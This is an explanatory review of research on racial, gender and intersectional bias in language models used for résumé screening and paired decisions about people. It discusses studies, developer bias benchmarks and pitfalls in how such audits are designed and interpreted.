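When compared by race alone, Black candidates scored 0.074 points lower than white candidates, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. That figure averages two opposite effects, since Black women scored 0.156 points above white women and Black men scored 0.303 points below white men. The interaction contrast for the chance of scoring 80 or more is 1.7 − (−1.4) − 1.4 + 0 = 1.7 percentage points. An audit by race alone would have missed the disadvantage of Black men, and an audit by sex alone would have found only that the model favours women.

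The same researchers later added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men below white men. Elsewhere, it describes both patterns as consistent across all five models, but "most" doesn't support that for the pattern involving Black men.

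An earlier study by Wilson and Caliskan, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, also found Black men worst off. It treated hiring as a search problem, using models that turn each text into a list of numbers. A résumé ranks highly if its numbers are close to those of the job description. White-associated names came out ahead in 85% of comparisons, according to the review of earlier work in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Ranking by similarity involves no yes-or-no question and no refusals, so this result is weak evidence of how a chatbot would decide.

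### Models from 2024 to 2026

Gao and colleagues found that most newer models reversed the race and sex gaps seen in GPT-3.5, the only 2023 model in their study. GPT-3.5 invited candidates with white-associated names 2.12 points more often than those with Black-associated names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-associated names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps lose significance after a correction for multiple tests. By sex, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of 12 later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

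The study is strong evidence that most of these later models did not favour white or male names in this task. Its claim about model generations is weaker, because GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023. Gao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points with the 1.6 points found in a field experiment on human recruiters at 108 large firms. But GPT-3.5 invited 91% of candidates, so white names were only about 2% more likely to be invited, while Black names were about a quarter more likely to be rejected. A screener that invites nine in ten people is also a poor proxy for one that has to narrow down a large pool.

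Although Gao and colleagues created Black and white candidates of both sexes, they report race and sex separately. A model that favours Black names on average could still penalise Black men if it favoured Black women strongly enough.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) removed names from résumés but left subtler cultural markers, then compared how models ranked eight groups defined by sex and ethnicity (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian). Chinese men did best, with an average rank of 1.32 when models compared candidates directly and 2.25 when they scored candidates and drew up a shortlist. When models scored candidates, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, and Malay women came last, at 6.64. In direct comparisons, men ranked above women among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but below them among Indian and Malay candidates. These results contradict any general rule that recent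 models favour women or minorities, and they show that models can still respond to sex and ethnicity after names are removed.

### Choosing one of two people

Many decisions require choosing one person over another. Rozado (2026) had 20 models make such choices based on documents about the two people. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the study as *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*. Twelve scenarios were favourable to the person chosen, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and 12 were unfavourable, such as a layoff or an eviction. The models saw each pair of documents twice, with the gender or ethnicity labels swapped the second time.

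In the favourable scenarios, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions. They judged each pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped, so a model that ignores gender picks the same document both times and chooses the woman once and the man once. The excess over 50% is therefore half the difference between the share of pairs in which the model chooses the woman both times and the share in which it chooses the man both times. Here that difference is 12.8 percentage points. When Rozado removed the explicit gender field but kept the names, the share of women chosen fell to 54.1%.

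In the unfavourable scenarios, such as layoffs and evictions, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time. If they had simply preferred women, they would have chosen him about 56% of the time. Recoding a label only renames the rates, but asking whom to lay off is a different question from asking whom to promote, and the models did not simply reverse their answers.

The differences by ethnicity were very small. White candidates were slightly less likely to get a favourable outcome when the prompt stated ethnicity, but this difference disappeared when the prompt gave only names. There were no significant differences in the unfavourable scenarios. Rozado tested gender and ethnicity in separate experiments, so opposite effects for Black men and Black women could have cancelled out here too.

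The order of the two candidates mattered more than gender. Models chose the person listed first in 57.2% of the favourable decisions in the gender comparisons. An auditor who always put the man first could have concluded that the models favour men, so an audit has to test each person in both positions.

### What abstention does to subgroup measures

Boufaied and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. In one, a Black man and a white woman walk past, and the question is who was trying to buy drugs. The ambiguous version of the story gives no evidence, so the correct answer is "unknown". The other version adds a sentence that identifies the person. The researchers kept only questions about two people who differ in both race and gender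 (5,232 questions) or in both race and economic status (2,880).

On the ambiguous questions about race and gender, five of the six models answered "unknown" at least 99% of the time, while Llama-3 did so 24% of the time. The questions about race and economic status were harder, and the same five models answered "unknown" 82% to 91% of the time.

The researchers then computed two subgroup measures, counting an answer that contradicts the stereotype as the favourable outcome. One is the size-weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues, and the other is differential fairness, which depends on the ratio between groups' rates. Frequent abstention can shrink the first and inflate the second. If a model is asked 260 questions about each of ten groups and answers "unknown" to all but two, giving favourable answers to both about the same group, that group's favourable rate is 0.8% and every other group's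 is zero. The size-weighted gap is 0.0007, which looks almost perfect, but differential fairness is infinite because the ratio divides by zero. Without those two answers, all rates would be zero and differential fairness would be 0, its best value.

In the published results on the ambiguous questions about race and gender, differential fairness also jumped from zero for Claude Sonnet 4 to unbounded for GPT-4o, although both models' accuracy rounded to 100%.

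The size-weighted gap stayed between 0 and 0.03 even on the questions with enough evidence, where abstention was much less common. The small size of each group is a likely reason. The data have 15 racial and ethnic labels, so there are up to 30 groups by race and gender. If there were 30 groups of equal size, a group with a favourable rate 60 percentage points below average would have a size-weighted gap of only 0.60 / 30 = 0.02.

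The accuracy figures are more informative for race and economic status. When the models had enough evidence to answer, they were right 72% to 80% of the time if the correct answer fitted a stereotype and 58% to 67% if it contradicted one. Differential fairness ranged from 0.36 to 1.11, so the best-treated group received favourable outcomes at 1.4 to 3 times the rate of the worst-treated group.

The corresponding figures for race and gender are doubtful. For all six models, the accuracy on questions that contradict a stereotype is identical to the stereotype bias score, which suggests that someone copied one column into the other. The study reports both that five of six models did better on questions that contradict a stereotype and that their answers strongly followed stereotypes. At least one of these findings probably lacks support.

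### What developers publish

Anthropic uses BBQ for its current generation of models too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, gives these results:

| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, enough evidence | Bias score, enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | 100% | 89.9% | −0.91% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 100% | 82.1% | −2.00% |
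| **Claude Mythos 5** | 99.9% | 84.1% | −1.84% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 98.6% | 72.4% | +1.77% |

Anthropic explains that a negative score comes from abstention. Even when the text identifies the right person, Mythos 5.1 is slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" if naming that person would confirm a stereotype. An analyst who dropped the non-answers would miss this. The scores combine attributes such as age, disability and race, with no breakdown by race and sex together. The questions are also about who did what in a story, which is a different task from deciding whether to approve a loan.

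OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card lists a single bias evaluation, for "first-person fairness". OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes this as a test of whether a user's name changes the answers they get, across two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The test doesn't cover decisions about people other than the user. A bank or employer therefore can't use either company's evaluation to find out how the model's approval rates differ between, for example, Black women and white men.

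### Why studies disagree about the direction

Even studies of the same model can disagree. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. The first study asked for a score out of 100 and applied a cutoff that about 35% of candidates passed. The second asked for a yes or no and got a yes for 91% of candidates. The résumés also differed, and the exact version of the model may have differed too. Neither study therefore shows that GPT-3.5 favours one sex in general.

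Rozado and Tamkin et al. both found that explicit labels tend to produce larger gaps than names. A name is a weaker signal, and an explicit mention of race may also trigger behaviour the developer trained into the model to prevent discrimination. Job applications usually contain a name and seldom state the applicant's race, so tests that use names are closer to ordinary hiring.

The choice of reference person can also change the apparent finding. In An and colleagues' results, white men do better than Black men and worse than both groups of women. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a nameless copy. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. One Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher with a male or female name than with no name. If such a penalty or bonus is equal for every group,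 comparing the groups with each other will not reveal it.

The gaps also vary with details of the prompt. In An and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 favoured women more strongly, and penalised Black men less, when candidates came from California or New York than when they came from Florida, Georgia or Texas. The researchers acknowledge that five states are too few to establish that politics is the reason. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews conflicting results on gender and suggests that the wording of job advertisements may affect which gender a model favours. In one study it cites, ChatGPT's assessments of candidates reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements in male-dominated fields.

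Finally, making a model choose between two people can magnify a slight preference. If a man and a woman are equally qualified, a tiny preference for women decides every choice between them, but it may never change a decision when the model assesses each person alone against a cutoff. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models favoured women in paired choices but rated men and women almost equally when they assessed résumés one at a time.

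### From prompt tests to deployed systems

A hiring system may use longer documents, a stricter cutoff, and a different model and instructions than most of these tests, and a recruiter may make the final decision. Human review doesn't guarantee that biased recommendations get corrected. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that preferred certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

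Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that fairness depends on context, so nobody can prescribe one fair outcome for a model with countless uses. They assign separate duties to the companies that provide models and those that deploy them. For the bank, a published swap test can help rule out a bad model, but it can't replace a test that uses the bank's own instructions, cutoff and model version. The bank would need to repeat its own test whenever it changed any of these.

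The swap test can't measure the real approval rates, because actual applicants differ in more than their names. The bank would still have to count its decisions by race and sex, and compute error rates once it knew which borrowers had repaid. If the swap test showed no gap but the real decisions did, the auditor would look for the cause in the other information the model receives, the cutoff, or how staff use the model's answers.
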